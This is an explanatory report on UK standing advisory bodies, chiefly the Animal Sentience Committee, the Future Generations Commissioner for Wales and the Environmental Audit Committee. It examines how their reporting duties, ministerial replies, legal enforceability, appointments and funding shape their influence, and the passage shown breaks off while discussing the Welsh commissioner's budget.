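# Standing advisory bodies that report on neglected interests, and whether the model suits catastrophic AI risk

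## What these bodies are and why governments create them

A reporting body is a standing committee, commissioner or parliamentary committee that reports on how government policy affects one interest that ordinary politics tends to overlook, such as that of animals or people not yet born. The UK has three well-documented examples. The Animal Sentience Committee examines whether UK ministers considered animal welfare when they made a policy. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales speaks for the people who will live there later. The Environmental Audit Committee, a group of members of parliament, checks every department's record on the environment. None of the three can stop a policy, but somebody in government is expected to respond to what they publish.

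Such bodies vary a good deal in law and in size, but each has four parts:

1. A protected interest, which the body exists to speak for.
2. A duty or a power to report. A reporting duty obliges the body to publish, usually at fixed intervals. A reporting power lets it publish, and it may choose not to.
3. Someone who receives the report, in most cases a parliament and the public along with it.
4. Someone who must answer it, usually a minister.

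The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* contains all four parts. The protected interest is the welfare of animals "as sentient beings", meaning creatures that can feel. The committee may report on any UK government policy outside the powers of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. It publishes its reports, and the Secretary of State must lay a response before Parliament within three months. A body without the fourth part, such as Scotland's Futures Forum, is closer to a think tank. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, count more than 100 events that the Forum organised between 2011 and 2016, and find their effect on policy hard to assess.

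### Why an interest goes unheard

Some of those affected by policy, such as animals, cannot vote against ministers who neglect them. The UK Parliament recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient in 2022, yet some of the country's main animal welfare laws still leave them out. Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, explains why he and 125 other academics and professionals wrote to ministers about this gap.

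Other harms, such as those from climate change, come late. A government that cuts emissions bears the cost this year, while much of the benefit goes to people in other countries or people not yet born. Jones and colleagues argue that governments have little incentive to act on catastrophic risks in general, even when almost everyone agrees that the risk is real, because whoever acts bears the cost while the benefits spread across the world and into the future.

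An interest can also fall between departments. In 2023 the UK's housing ministry was taking a bill through Parliament that gave renters a right to ask for a pet. The ministry's impact assessment implied perhaps 0.6 million more pets in England, which would need care or rehoming. But animal welfare belongs to a different ministry and a different body of law, so the bill did not explicitly mention it, as the Animal Sentience Committee's *Renters (Reform) Bill report* (2024) records. Housing officials had consulted Dogs Trust and Battersea, two large charities for dogs and cats, but nobody about the welfare of rabbits, reptiles or fish.

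### Three forms

The Animal Sentience Committee is a panel of experts hosted by a ministry. The environment secretary appoints its six members, who include a practising vet and an agricultural economist, and the committee chooses which policies to examine in any central department. It came out of Brexit, as campaigners wanted to keep the EU requirement that member states pay full regard to animal welfare in several policy areas. World Animal Protection's *Animal Sentience Act* credits a petition of over 100,000 signatures with the government's 2019 promise to legislate. A 2017 draft bill would have placed the duty directly on government, but critics objected that this was unclear and would invite lawsuits. Gans (2024), in *Animal Rights Scrutiny*, recounts that a committee of MPs recommended reports to Parliament in place of the courts, and the eventual Act followed that route, so the committee's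 weakness was deliberate. An older panel, the Animal Welfare Committee, already advises on what is good for animals. The sentience committee asks only whether ministers paid "all due regard" to them, which means considering their welfare properly and does not dictate any particular decision.

Wales has a single commissioner with a supporting office. Minnis (2026) describes the role in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The commissioner serves for seven years as a "guardian of the interests of future generations", oversees 55 public bodies, from the Welsh ministers to the National Library, and must publish an assessment in the year before each Senedd election. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations. This is a stronger duty than ministers have towards the Animal Sentience Committee,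 but Jones and colleagues overstate it when they list the commissioner's recommendations as binding. They point to cross-party support and "conscious exceptionalism", a wish among Welsh politicians to distinguish themselves from their English counterparts, to explain why Wales has a commissioner and England does not.

The Environmental Audit Committee is a select committee, a group of members of a parliament who examine government policy, take evidence and publish reports. Its founding order, in Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament, gave it fifteen members and the power "to send for persons, papers and records". Most select committees follow one department, but this one covers all of them. Green Gown Awards' *Environmental Audit Committee* traces that idea to a Labour policy document of 1994 and then to the party's 1997 manifesto. Labour had promised to put the environment at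 the heart of policy-making, and the aim was to bring it into decisions "in every department at every level" (Hansard, 2001). The committee criticised the new government that had created it from its first report, which, according to PoliticsHome's *25 years of the Environmental Audit Committee*, listed the places where the government's pre-budget report was less green than promised. Ministers reply to the committee by convention, as no statute obliges them to.

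### It can embarrass and inform, but it cannot forbid

Of the more familiar institutions whose work looks similar, regulators are the easiest to tell apart because they can punish. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, internet companies must remove material that promotes animal torture. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the rule and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). The Animal Sentience Committee examined the same Act and found a gap. The Act takes its definition of illegal cruelty from an older law that bans causing the suffering but not filming it or sharing the film. The committee concluded that ministers had not paid all due regard to animals when they chose that definition. It published this conclusion but had no power to do more.

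An auditor checks conduct against a standard, usually for every body on a list and on a timetable. Wales has both an auditor and a commissioner. The Auditor General must examine each public body at least once per electoral cycle, to see whether it followed the law's sustainable development principle when it set its objectives and acted on them. The commissioner can choose what to examine, and is also meant to promote the interest through advice and persuasion as well as assessment. The two kinds of role overlap. Minnis notes that the Auditor General and the commissioner have signed a memorandum of understanding because their roles are so alike, and the Environmental Audit Committee has "audit" in its name and remit.

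An ombudsman takes complaints from individuals, whereas the Environmental Audit Committee says it does not look at individual cases. Hungary combined the two models between 2008 and 2012. Its commissioner for future generations investigated citizens' complaints about the environment, took many of them to court and could call for a halt to damaging activity, with police support. Jones and colleagues credit the office with many successes but think that individual complaints consumed much of its resources.

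A one-off inquiry may investigate more deeply than any of these bodies, but it closes once it has reported, and nobody then has the job of checking what happened next. Egan's petition *Launch a public inquiry into the regulation of animal experimentation*, open until March 2027, asks for such an inquiry on laboratory animals. A standing body can return to a subject. When the tenancy bill fell at the 2024 election and a new government brought in its own version, the Animal Sentience Committee published a note on how the two differed.

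Some legislatures have given these bodies strong powers. Israel's commissioner for future generations had, in effect, a veto over bills, and the office lasted one five-year term. Hungary's lost most of its powers after four years. Jones and colleagues conclude that politicians abolish the strong bodies and tolerate only those too weak to bring about large changes. A body that lasts will therefore probably be one that can only advise, so its designers need to explain how advice could make a difference.

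### How advice without force could change policy

Officials who know that a committee may pick a bill apart have a reason to fix its weaknesses first. Researchers at University College London heard this repeatedly when they studied seven select committees and interviewed more than 50 people in and around Parliament and government. *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'*, a summary from the study's funder, the Nuffield Foundation, reports that insiders ask "how would this look if exposed by the committee" and change policy accordingly. This is the most interesting of the possible mechanisms because it would work even on policies that the committee never examines, provided officials think an examination is likely enough to worry about. The committees in that study were made up of MPs, and each watched a single department. The Animal Sentience Committee has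 six part-time members for the whole of central government, and its web page listed ten reports in April 2026, so a civil servant in the transport ministry could reasonably take the chance that it won't examine their policy.

Reports also help MPs question ministers. Few MPs have time to find out how a veterinary medicines regulation affects animals, but they can use a report to decide what to ask the minister. The UK Parliament's *ASC Library Request*, a letter of January 2026, calls the committee's reports "a valuable resource for parliamentarians". The public may also learn from the reports if they hear about them. Mills (2022), in *'Animals as sentient beings'*, doubted that they would. The committee had not yet started work, but it would have to rely on its ministry's press office, whereas two earlier advisory bodies on biotechnology had run their own and drawn considerable attention.

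Ministers also have a duty to reply to the Animal Sentience Committee's recommendations. The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes*, from Defra, the environment ministry that hosts the committee, give the purpose of this duty as getting ministers to engage with recommendations "in appropriate detail". A minister who has to write down reasons may discover that there are none, or at least has to put a weak one on the record. The duty can extend well beyond Defra. The housing secretary presented the UK government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee* (2024) on the tenancy bill, so the housing ministry had to address pets in writing. But the duty doesn't guarantee much reasoning. On the gap in the Online Safety Act, the UK government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee Online Safety Act report* opens by acknowledging the criticism and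 promising to monitor the policy, which commits nobody to much.

### The rival theory

A more cynical explanation is that these bodies exist because they are weak. Voters care about animals or about their grandchildren, and ministers want credit for caring too, preferably without giving up anything they had planned. A committee that can only write reports lets them do this.

The cynic has some material. Ministers declined to take a duty that courts could enforce and created a committee instead. Octopuses and lobsters got legal recognition, which cost very little, and are still waiting for the protection that would cost fishermen and restaurants something. In September 2026 the UK government's *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2026) thanked the committee for its "validation" of the way ministers had handled a law on glue traps. And in November, when the committee found that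 the environment ministry had paid due regard to welfare in its deer and grey squirrel policies, the headline was ShootingUK's *Sentience committee backs deer culling policy* (2026). A finding that officials had thought about the deer reached readers as an endorsement of the cull. (The committee also wanted a review of shooters' competence, which did not make the headline.)

Select committees face the same suspicion. The academics Hood and Lodge gave evidence to one and wondered afterwards, in *Appearing in front of a Select Committee*, whether they had influenced anything or had served as "convenient political cover for positions already taken".

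### What would count as evidence

Both theories can be true of one body, on different policies or in different years. They are hard to tell apart because much of what a reporting body produces fits either. A favourable verdict, for example, could mean that officials feared the committee and prepared carefully, or that the committee was soft and would have passed them anyway. Timing sometimes helps to separate the two. Parliament passed the glue traps law in 2022, but the committee did not have its full membership until May 2023, so fear of the committee cannot explain the care that ministers took over that law. A high rate of accepted recommendations is also ambiguous, since governments readily accept advice to do what they were about to do. Gans found this in two early replies, where the government answered the only recommendations by saying it had always intended to do what they proposed.

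Better evidence for the hopeful theory would be a department giving up a provision it wanted, either after a report or in expectation of one. Drafts that changed before publication would count, as would officials explaining in interviews why they changed them, departments starting to approach the body early and unprompted, and MPs using a report to win an amendment. Evidence for the cynical theory would include ministers citing the body's existence when they refuse a stronger law, recommendations that succeed only when they require no real concession, and a protected interest that does no better across government than before the body existed.

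The tenancy bill shows how difficult it is to judge whether a committee has influenced policy. The Animal Sentience Committee had complained that tenants might wait up to 42 days, plus a further seven, for a landlord's answer about a pet. It asked ministers to think further about tenants' existing pets, but it never asked for a 28-day limit. After an election, a different party took office and wrote its own bill, which cut the 42 days to 28. The committee's *Additional note* (2024) welcomed the change as "in line with" its recommendation. The change may have come from the committee, or from ministers who wanted to be quicker and kinder to tenants in general. The two published bills don't show which, though the drafting papers or a candid official could.

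## Writing the reporting duty into law

Anyone drafting a law for a reporting body must decide what question the body answers, what triggers a report, whether reporting is mandatory or optional, who must reply and how soon, and what a court could do if someone fails to comply. Four British texts settle these points differently.

The UK Parliament's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 has six sections, the last of which covers formalities such as the Act's short title. Section 1 requires the Secretary of State to "establish and maintain" the Animal Sentience Committee and lets the minister choose its members and set their terms. Section 2 covers the committee's reports, and section 3 covers the minister's reply. Section 4 brings the committee under the laws on public records and freedom of information, so outsiders can ask for its papers. Section 5 lists the animals covered: all vertebrates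 except humans, cephalopod molluscs such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs. Ministers can add other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament agree, but the section does not let them remove any animal from the list.

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* created the Welsh commissioner. The *Climate Change Act 2008* governs the Climate Change Committee, which advises on the UK's emissions targets and works to the strictest timetable of the four bodies. The Environmental Audit Committee operates under a standing order, a rule the Commons uses to run its own business, rather than a statute. The House of Commons' *152A Environmental Audit Committee* (1997) includes the order and all its later versions.

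| Body | What it has to judge | Must it report? | Who must reply, and by when | What a court could probably enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Sentience Committee | Whether ministers had "all due regard" to a policy's possible harm to animals | No, it may | A Secretary of State, within three months, leaving out recesses | Setting up the committee; the reply and its deadline |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Whether public bodies allow for long-term effects and meet their own objectives | One report per electoral cycle; reviews are optional | The body under review, with no deadline | Duties to take certain things into account; perhaps the reply |
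| Climate Change Committee | Whether the UK is on course for its carbon budgets and its 2050 target | Yes, every year, usually by 30 June | A Secretary of State, by 15 October, unless ministers extend the date | The report and the reply |
| Environmental Audit Committee | How far government policy helps the environment and sustainable development | Yes, but only "from time to time" | Nobody under the order; ministers reply by convention | Nothing |

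### Judging results or judging process

The Climate Change Committee must give its views each year on the progress made towards the carbon budgets, the further progress needed, and whether the country is likely to meet the budgets. Carbon budgets are legal ceilings on emissions over a set period. The committee can judge results this way because Parliament put the targets in the same Act as the reporting duty. The Environmental Audit Committee has a less secure basis for judging results. Its order requires it to audit departments against "such targets as may be set for them" by ministers, so a government that sets few targets leaves little to audit. The Commons raised the committee's membership from fifteen to sixteen within six weeks of creating it, but the remit had the same wording in 2022 as in 1997.

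There is no national target for animal welfare, and the Animal Sentience Committee doesn't need one to do its work. Under section 2, it gives its views on whether ministers, in forming a policy, had all due regard to the ways in which it might harm animals. Mike Radford, who teaches animal welfare law at the University of Aberdeen, told MPs on 19 July 2021, while the bill was before Parliament, that the new committee could not comment on the merits of a policy or on the weight a minister gave to animals when deciding (Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2021). A minister who studies the harm carefully and goes ahead anyway has therefore shown all due regard.

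The Welsh Act mixes the two approaches. In a section 20 review, the commissioner can examine both how a public body set its objectives and whether it is meeting them. But each body writes its own objectives, so a cautious body can choose ones that are easy to meet.

The animals Act also refers only to "adverse" effects. Radford, writing for the UK Centre for Animal Law on the day the government published the bill, regretted that the Animal Sentience Committee could not recommend ways for a policy to improve animals' lives. Marc Casale, Defra's head of animal welfare, interpreted the word more broadly. In the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021) for 7 September, he said government lawyers had advised him that failing to provide for natural behaviour or good feelings also counts as an adverse effect. If so, the Animal Sentience Committee can consider more than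 the wording suggests, though Parliament could easily have written this into the Act.

### What "all due regard" means

The Act doesn't define its central phrase. Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, sets out two ways to read it. On a broad reading, the committee could ask whether ministers had chosen the policy that does animals the least harm, which would rule out many policies. On a narrow reading, it would ask only whether ministers had acknowledged the animals' interests, even if they then disregarded them. He thought much would depend on who sat on the committee.

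The broad reading is hard to square with the text, which concerns the attention ministers paid and does not mention whether a kinder policy was available. Defra also rejects it in its explanatory notes, where it asks the committee to assess the "type and level of consideration" given to animals and adds that welfare need not take precedence over other aims. But the narrow reading makes "all due" redundant. Radford illustrated this to the MPs with their own chairman. If the chairman knows that a session should end but carries on because he wants to, he has had regard to the time and ignored it. To have all due regard, he would have to consider the matter in rather more detail. Radford added that the phrase is not a legal term with a fixed meaning.

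Views differed on how much detail "all due regard" requires. Nick Palmer, then head of the farm animal charity Compassion in World Farming UK, discussed a trade deal with Australia, where some farmers cut skin from sheep's hindquarters to prevent flystrike. Ministers had defended Australian standards by citing one international organisation, and he thought that a single source would not amount to all due regard. McCulloch (2021) went much further in *Written evidence submitted by Dr Steven McCulloch*, arguing that the phrase entails an animal welfare impact assessment, which estimates how many animals a policy affects, how severely and for how long, followed by an ethical review that weighs their interests against those of people. This would be a good way to make policy, but the Act mentions neither step. Lord Benyon, the environment minister who took the bill through the House of Lords,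 told MPs that a blanket requirement for assessments would be something of a "window dressing", because most policy hardly affects animals.

The history of the wording shows the risk of relying on adjectives. The EU treaty had required "full regard", but Casale said he had been advised that this did not work in English law. Benyon told the MPs that "due regard" was stronger than "regard", but Casale then said that the lawyers saw little practical difference. A drafter who wants a demanding test would do better to list what a department must produce, such as an estimate of the animals affected and a note of the alternatives it considered.

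### What sets off a report

The Climate Change Committee reports on a fixed schedule. Under the Act, the Animal Sentience Committee can start a report at any time, on any government policy that "is being or has been" made or carried out. Casale hoped that it would start early, while a department was still consulting, and suggest what evidence to collect.

Others worried more about how far back the committee could look. The Countryside Alliance's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill* (2021), a briefing from a group that campaigns for rural life and field sports, pointed out that the committee could pass judgment on decisions by ministers who had long since left office. Lord Trees and two other peers tabled an amendment, printed in the UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report*, to limit the committee to examining the process behind policies made after its creation. Benyon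 answered that a committee that chose to "rake over old coals" would not be doing its job properly. The Alliance replied, correctly, that the bill nevertheless allowed this. The final Act does too, and the committee has since looked back at the glue traps law.

A self-starting body needs to know what is going on, but the Act doesn't require departments to tell the Animal Sentience Committee that a policy is coming, so the committee must rely on their goodwill. The draft terms of reference, as quoted by the Countryside Alliance, stated that departments had no legal duty to consult it. McCulloch had asked for advance notice, relevant documents and access to the ministers and officials in charge. He also proposed an Animal Sentience Strategy, in which the government would announce at the start of each parliamentary session which of its plans were likely to affect animals. The Act includes none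 of this. By contrast, the Welsh commissioner can require a body under review to hand over any information the commissioner thinks relevant, unless another law forbids it, and the Environmental Audit Committee can send for people and papers.

### May or must

Under the Act, the committee "may" produce a report but doesn't have to, so it could publish nothing for five years without breaking the law. It must publish any report it does write, but the duties to maintain the committee and reply to it fall on ministers.

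In the House of Lords, the Green peer Baroness Jones moved to replace "may" with "must" (*My amendment 20 to the Animal Welfare Bill*, 2021). The sentence she sought to amend covers "any government policy", so on a literal reading the committee would have had to report on every policy, past and present. Under the draft terms of reference, members working 15 to 20 days each were expected to produce six to eight substantial reports a year. A workable duty needs to specify how many reports are due, when they are due or what they must cover.

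Radford saw both merit and risk in the power. Wide discretion gives the committee "the maximum room for manoeuvre", but makes its effectiveness depend entirely on how it chooses to work and how it is able to. That in turn depends on its membership, authority and independence, and the bill contained almost nothing about these. In Defra's notes, the duty to "maintain" the committee includes providing the resources it needs, but the notes are not part of the Act.

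The Welsh Act requires the commissioner to publish a future generations report once per electoral cycle and allows section 20 reviews in between. The reporting period opens when the Welsh Government publishes its study of future trends and closes a year before the next Senedd election, so the parties have the commissioner's assessment while they write their manifestos. During this period the commissioner must consult every public body under the Act, as well as trade unions, businesses, voluntary organisations and residents of each council area.

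This arrangement is sensible because the compulsory report guarantees that something is published, while the optional reviews let the commissioner investigate problems where they arise. It has two drawbacks. The first is that the report's due date is tied to elections, so it moves when they do. Senedd terms have dropped from five years to four, and the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) warns that the change will reduce the commissioner's capacity for other work. Welsh ministers can alter the reporting period by regulation, which would help, but it also lets them reschedule a report that may criticise them. The second drawback is that optional powers may go unused. Partly because reviews are expensive, the commissioners carried out only two section 20 reviews in ten years, both under the first commissioner, Sophie Howe. Her successor, Derek Walker,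 told the Senedd committee that this power, the strongest he had, was "not a strong power".

### Who replies, and how soon

Under section 3 of the animals Act, "the Secretary of State" must lay a response before Parliament within three months of publication. In UK statutes, that phrase means any cabinet minister who holds the title. Tim Bonner, chief executive of the Countryside Alliance, thought the environment secretary would have to answer for the transport department's mistakes, but Benyon confirmed that the minister responsible for the policy would reply.

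Ministers can have much longer than three months to reply, because the clock stops when Parliament is dissolved for an election or prorogued (formally closed between sessions). It also stops during any break of four or more days when both Houses are away, so ordinary weekends count towards the deadline but recesses do not. In a year with the usual summer and party-conference recesses, ministers can lawfully wait until about mid-December to reply to a report published in mid-July, and by then the policy may be law. The rule is reasonable, since it exists so that ministers can lay their reply before a sitting Parliament, but the committee has to plan its publication dates around it.

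The Climate Change Act avoids such arithmetic by setting fixed dates. The Climate Change Committee reports by 30 June, or by 15 July in the second year after a budget period ends, when it must also explain how the country met or missed that budget. Under section 37, in *Part 2 The Committee on Climate Change*, the government must reply by 15 October. The minister who owes the reply can extend this deadline by an order that takes effect unless Parliament objects. Ministers did so in 2023. *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2023), a legal update from the certification company NQA, gives the new date as 31 October and records that the order came into force on 14 October, the day before the reply was due.

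Drafters also have to decide what a reply must contain. The animals Act requires only "a response", so a short, courteous paragraph would satisfy it. The Climate Change Act requires a response "to the points raised", which makes difficult points harder to ignore. The Welsh Act goes furthest and comes close to a comply-or-explain rule. Under section 22, a public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it is satisfied that there is good reason not to, or decides on an alternative. It must publish its response, and if it does not follow the recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative it proposes.

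That rule is narrower than summaries of the Welsh Act tend to suggest. It applies to recommendations from a section 20 review, of which there have been two so far, but not to the commissioner's everyday advice or the large report before each election. Section 22 also sets no deadline, so it is hard to say when a body that hasn't replied has broken it. A new law could combine the Welsh rules on what a reply must contain with a fixed date for replying, as in the Climate Change Act.

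### What a court could enforce

Someone who thinks a public body has broken the law can ask for judicial review, in which a judge decides only whether the body acted lawfully, not whether it acted wisely. Fear of such cases had counted against the 2017 draft bill, which placed a direct duty on ministers. Benyon told the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee that the new version allowed challenges only for failing to set up the committee or failing to reply to a report within three months. Palmer, from an animal charity, said he had suggested something like this structure to Defra because, as a former MP, he knew ministers would never accept the threat of a court case every month or two. His charity had brought only four judicial reviews in fifty years, because the loser may have to pay both sides' costs.

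Bonner was not reassured, because he thought a report finding that a minister had not paid all due regard would help anyone who wanted to challenge the policy in court. David Illingworth, commenting on Jowitt's article, argued the opposite. He said that a minister who rejects the committee's advice acts unlawfully only if it was irrational to overlook it, and that publishing a reasoned reply is likely to prevent that argument. On this view, the duty to respond protects ministers in the courts while exposing them to scrutiny in Parliament. Both predictions could be right in different cases. A critical report would help a claimant most where the minister's reply lacked substance, so the duty at least gives departments a selfish motive for writing a proper one.

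Witnesses also disagreed about whether a short law is safer than a long one. Radford agreed that the committee shields ministers, but warned that vague drafting invites a different kind of challenge, over how the minister chose the members or whether the committee had exceeded its remit. Palmer thought that every extra detail would give lawyers more to argue about. Benyon agreed with Palmer, saying that if the law required three vets and one was off sick when the committee made a decision, an opponent could challenge the decision. Radford said of a similar worry about fixed terms of office that the word "normally" would deal with it. His position seems stronger, since other statutory committees manage with detailed rules.

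Welsh ministers deliberately chose not to give people legally enforceable rights under the 2015 Act. But Caer Smyth, a legal academic at Cardiff University, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that some of its duties looked "amenable to judicial review". Her examples were section 5(3), which requires public bodies to take account of five ways of working, such as long-term thinking and prevention, and section 14(2), which requires them to take account of ministers' guidance. These duties concern procedure, so a claimant could at best show that a body had skipped a step. But courts have long enforced similar duties in environmental impact assessment, and on the same reasoning they could presumably order a body to publish its response to a section 20 review.

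Several organisations told the Senedd committee that nobody had yet successfully used the Act to overturn a public body's decision, and one cited failed attempts to stop fast food outlets. The committee recommended that the next Welsh Government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. That power would help with cost, which deters most claimants, but the commissioner would still need a duty clear enough for a judge to apply. None of this applies to the Environmental Audit Committee, because the courts do not supervise how the Commons runs its committees. A minister who ignored one of its reports would answer only to other MPs.

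### The argument over the 2021 bill

Nearly everyone who gave evidence on the sentience bill complained that it was too thin, but they feared opposite things. The Countryside Alliance feared that campaigners might capture the committee. It objected in its briefing that the bill did not define "policy", fix the committee's membership or limit its powers, and that terms of reference could not make up for this because they are too easy to change. It feared that the committee would be a "Trojan horse" for attacks on farming and wildlife management, and that ministers would avoid hard decisions for fear of a bad report. Bonner also thought it strange that animals should get a statutory committee when ministers had told rural people that a change of culture in Whitehall would be enough for them.

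Animal lawyers thought the same gaps would make it easy for ministers to neglect the committee. Radford noted that the bill did not require ministers to have regard to animals, or the committee to be independent or its members expert, and that it provided no secretariat, resources or powers. In his evidence he called the bill "the legislative equivalent of crowdfunding", because Defra had published an idea and seemed to be waiting for others to work it out. McCulloch thought the bill outsourced the government's responsibility to a committee. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who had reviewed the science of crab and octopus sentience for Defra, supported the bill but conceded that a duty to reply was "not very much in the way of teeth".

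Ministers defended a middle course between a declaration and a prescriptive law. Benyon argued that the EU's declaration had achieved little and that an over-prescriptive law would set off a "lawyers' feeding frenzy". He said an expert committee would inform ministers while leaving them free to put the economy or religious custom first. He wanted the details in terms of reference, which the government could update without taking up Parliament's time. Jo Churchill, the minister in the Commons, told MPs that the committee had no power to make value judgments and that ministers did not have to accept its findings, according to TheyWorkForYou's record of the debate, *Clause 1*.

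Some supporters of the bill also overstated what it would do. *Detailed Briefing Second Reading of Animal Welfare Sentience Bill* (2022), by Better Deal for Animals, a coalition of animal charities, accused the critics of exaggerating the committee's powers. But it also told MPs that the bill would give ministers "a responsibility" to consider animals' welfare when making policy. The bill contains no such duty. It requires ministers to answer the committee when it asks whether they considered animals, in the hope that they will do so in order to have a good answer.

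The government conceded very little. Lord Herbert, who chaired the Countryside Alliance, complained of the "serial rejection" of amendments on past policies, membership and judicial review in a speech he published as *Nick calls for amendments to the Animal Sentience Bill* (Herbert, 2021). The committee's membership and powers stayed as vague as before. Ministers did extend the bill to octopuses, crabs and their relatives after Birch's review. In the Commons they also accepted one amendment, which the charities thought unnecessary, according to Better Deal for Animals' *BDFA briefing on Animal Sentience Bill Commons amendments* (2022). It became section 2(5), which requires the committee's recommendations to respect laws and customs on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage.

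Those words come from the EU treaty, where they covered practices such as bullfighting. In the UK they matter most for religious slaughter without stunning. The clause restricts only what the committee may recommend, so the committee could apparently still find that ministers had failed to consider the animals. But a recommendation to require stunning might exceed the committee's legal powers, and an opponent could then take the committee to court.

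## Appointing members and funding the work

Ministers can weaken an advisory body by appointing people who won't make trouble or by leaving it short of money, however carefully Parliament writes its reporting duty. Asking who holds each of six controls is more useful than asking whether the body is "independent", which is too vague to help much. The controls are appointing the members, dismissing them, setting the budget, employing the staff, choosing the topics and approving the reports. In the table, a control is strong if someone outside the government being examined holds it, weak if ministers or their officials hold it, and partial if it is shared or limited by rules.

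| Control | Animal Sentience Committee | Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Environmental Audit Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing | Weak: the environment secretary | Partial: the First Minister, with a Senedd hearing | Strong: MPs elect the chair, and parties elect their own members |
| Dismissing | Weak: the environment secretary, who also judges performance | Partial: ministers, on grounds such as unfitness | Strong: the House of Commons |
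| Budget | Weak: Defra | Weak: Welsh ministers, one year at a time | Strong: the House of Commons |
| Staff | Weak: Defra officials | Strong: the commissioner | Strong: Commons staff, with help from the National Audit Office |
| Topics | Strong, with some steering from Defra | Strong | Strong |
| Approving reports | Strong: the committee's chair | Strong: the commissioner | Partial: a majority of members, who usually belong to the governing party |

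Ministers in both London and Cardiff gave up control over what the body examines and concludes, but kept most of their control over appointments and funding. This makes sense for ministers, because blocking a report would cause a scandal, whereas a small budget looks like ordinary thrift. But their control over funding can undermine the body's independence, because the freedom to choose topics is worth little if the body cannot afford to investigate them.

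### A committee inside a ministry

The Animal Sentience Committee's *Terms of Reference* (2023), issued by its host ministry, Defra, put the environment secretary in charge of membership and give the committee no role in choosing its members. The minister recruits members by open competition, usually for a four-year term with one possible renewal. The Commissioner for Public Appointments regulates many similar appointments but not these, though the minister "will generally adhere" to the usual guidelines.

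The minister can also dismiss a member whose performance, attendance or conduct has been "unsatisfactory". Attendance is easy to check, but "performance" is vague, and nobody outside government has to agree to the dismissal. A better rule would list specific grounds for dismissal and require a parliamentary committee's consent.

A minister who wanted a quieter committee would probably let appointments lapse rather than dismiss anyone, since sacking a respected vet would make the news. The committee reached its full membership in May 2023, so if ministers gave everyone the usual four years, the first terms run out in 2027. Defra officials make up the secretariat that handles reappointments.

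The Animal Sentience Committee's *Register of members' interests* (2024) lists ties to farming, government and egg companies as well as to animal welfare. It doesn't support the Countryside Alliance's earlier fear that campaigners would capture the committee. The chair, Michael Seals, owned a farm in Derbyshire and had previously chaired the Animal Health and Welfare Board for England, which advises ministers. Penny Hawkins ran the department for animals in science at the RSPCA, the animal welfare charity. Richard Bennett, an agricultural economist, occasionally did paid reviews for Defra. Christine Nicol, an expert on hens, had received research funding from Defra, the RSPCA and egg companies, all of it paid to her universities.

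None of this is improper. Most people who know enough about hen welfare to judge a policy on it have worked with somebody who has a stake in the outcome. The committee manages the problem mainly through disclosure. Its one firm rule is that a member who has advised a department on a policy through another expert committee must stay out of the sentience committee's scrutiny of any related decision. But disclosure does little to address conflicts over future income, and the ministry the committee scrutinises most is also a large funder of research on farm animals.

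#### What the money buys

Members are expected to work 15 to 20 days a year at £300 a day, and the chair at least 20 days at £500 a day. If the chair and five members each worked 20 days, their fees would total £40,000. They would work 120 days between them, about half a full-time employee's working year. Those days have to cover meetings, visits, reading and drafting for a remit that includes every central department.

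Defra does not expect total spending on the committee to exceed £500,000 a year. Neither the terms nor the ministry's notes on the duty to "maintain" the committee give a minimum figure, so a later minister could spend far less and still comply with the terms.

Because members have so little time, the staff matter a great deal, and Defra employs them. They support meetings, help to plan the work, publish the reports, answer freedom of information requests and monitor spending. They can also approve fees for members' work outside meetings, such as research and drafting, "within available budgets". A senior Defra official oversees expenditure, conflicts of interest and complaints. If the committee wanted to spend ten extra days on a report about Defra, Defra officials would have to agree to pay for the work.

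Staffing the body from the ministry it examines most often has advantages. Ministry officials know which team is writing a policy and whom to call, and a separate office would spend much of a small budget on rent and payroll. Borrowing staff from several departments, or from an audit office, could keep most of these benefits without making the body depend on that ministry.

#### Where the committee is free

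The Animal Sentience Committee chooses its own topics and publishes reports in its own name, without review or approval by any other body. Members try to reach a consensus, and reports include any differences of view, but the chair makes the final decision on what a report contains. The chair's appointment is therefore by far the most important of the six appointments.

The committee chooses its own topics, but Defra steers that choice. The Act covers "any government policy", whereas under Defra's terms the committee is "not expected" to consider fiscal policy or individual operational decisions, such as planning rulings. Defra also suggests that it may wish to prioritise the current government's decisions. Leaving out individual rulings is reasonable, because they could overwhelm six part-time members. Leaving out fiscal policy is harder to defend, since a tax relief on farm buildings could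 affect more animals than most bills do. An expectation in a ministry's document cannot override an Act, so the committee could presumably examine a tax anyway, but its members would then depend on the environment secretary to renew their appointments.

### A separate office on a ministry's allowance

The Welsh commissioner is considerably more independent of government. The office hires its own staff, and the Auditor General audits its accounts. The First Minister appoints the commissioner, but a Senedd committee questioned Derek Walker before he took up the post. The seven-year term also adds to the commissioner's independence. Walker started in March 2023 and has already outlasted the First Minister who appointed him.

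Ministers still decide what the office can spend. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Annual Report 2024-2025* gives its core funding for that year as £1.61 million. That is about 5p for every £1,000 the public sector spends. *Future generations law ‘lacks teeth and funding’* (Haines, 2025) reports that Calvin Jones, an environmental economist, told a Senedd hearing it was "absolutely laughable" to expect a body of that size to guide a public sector worth about £30 billion.

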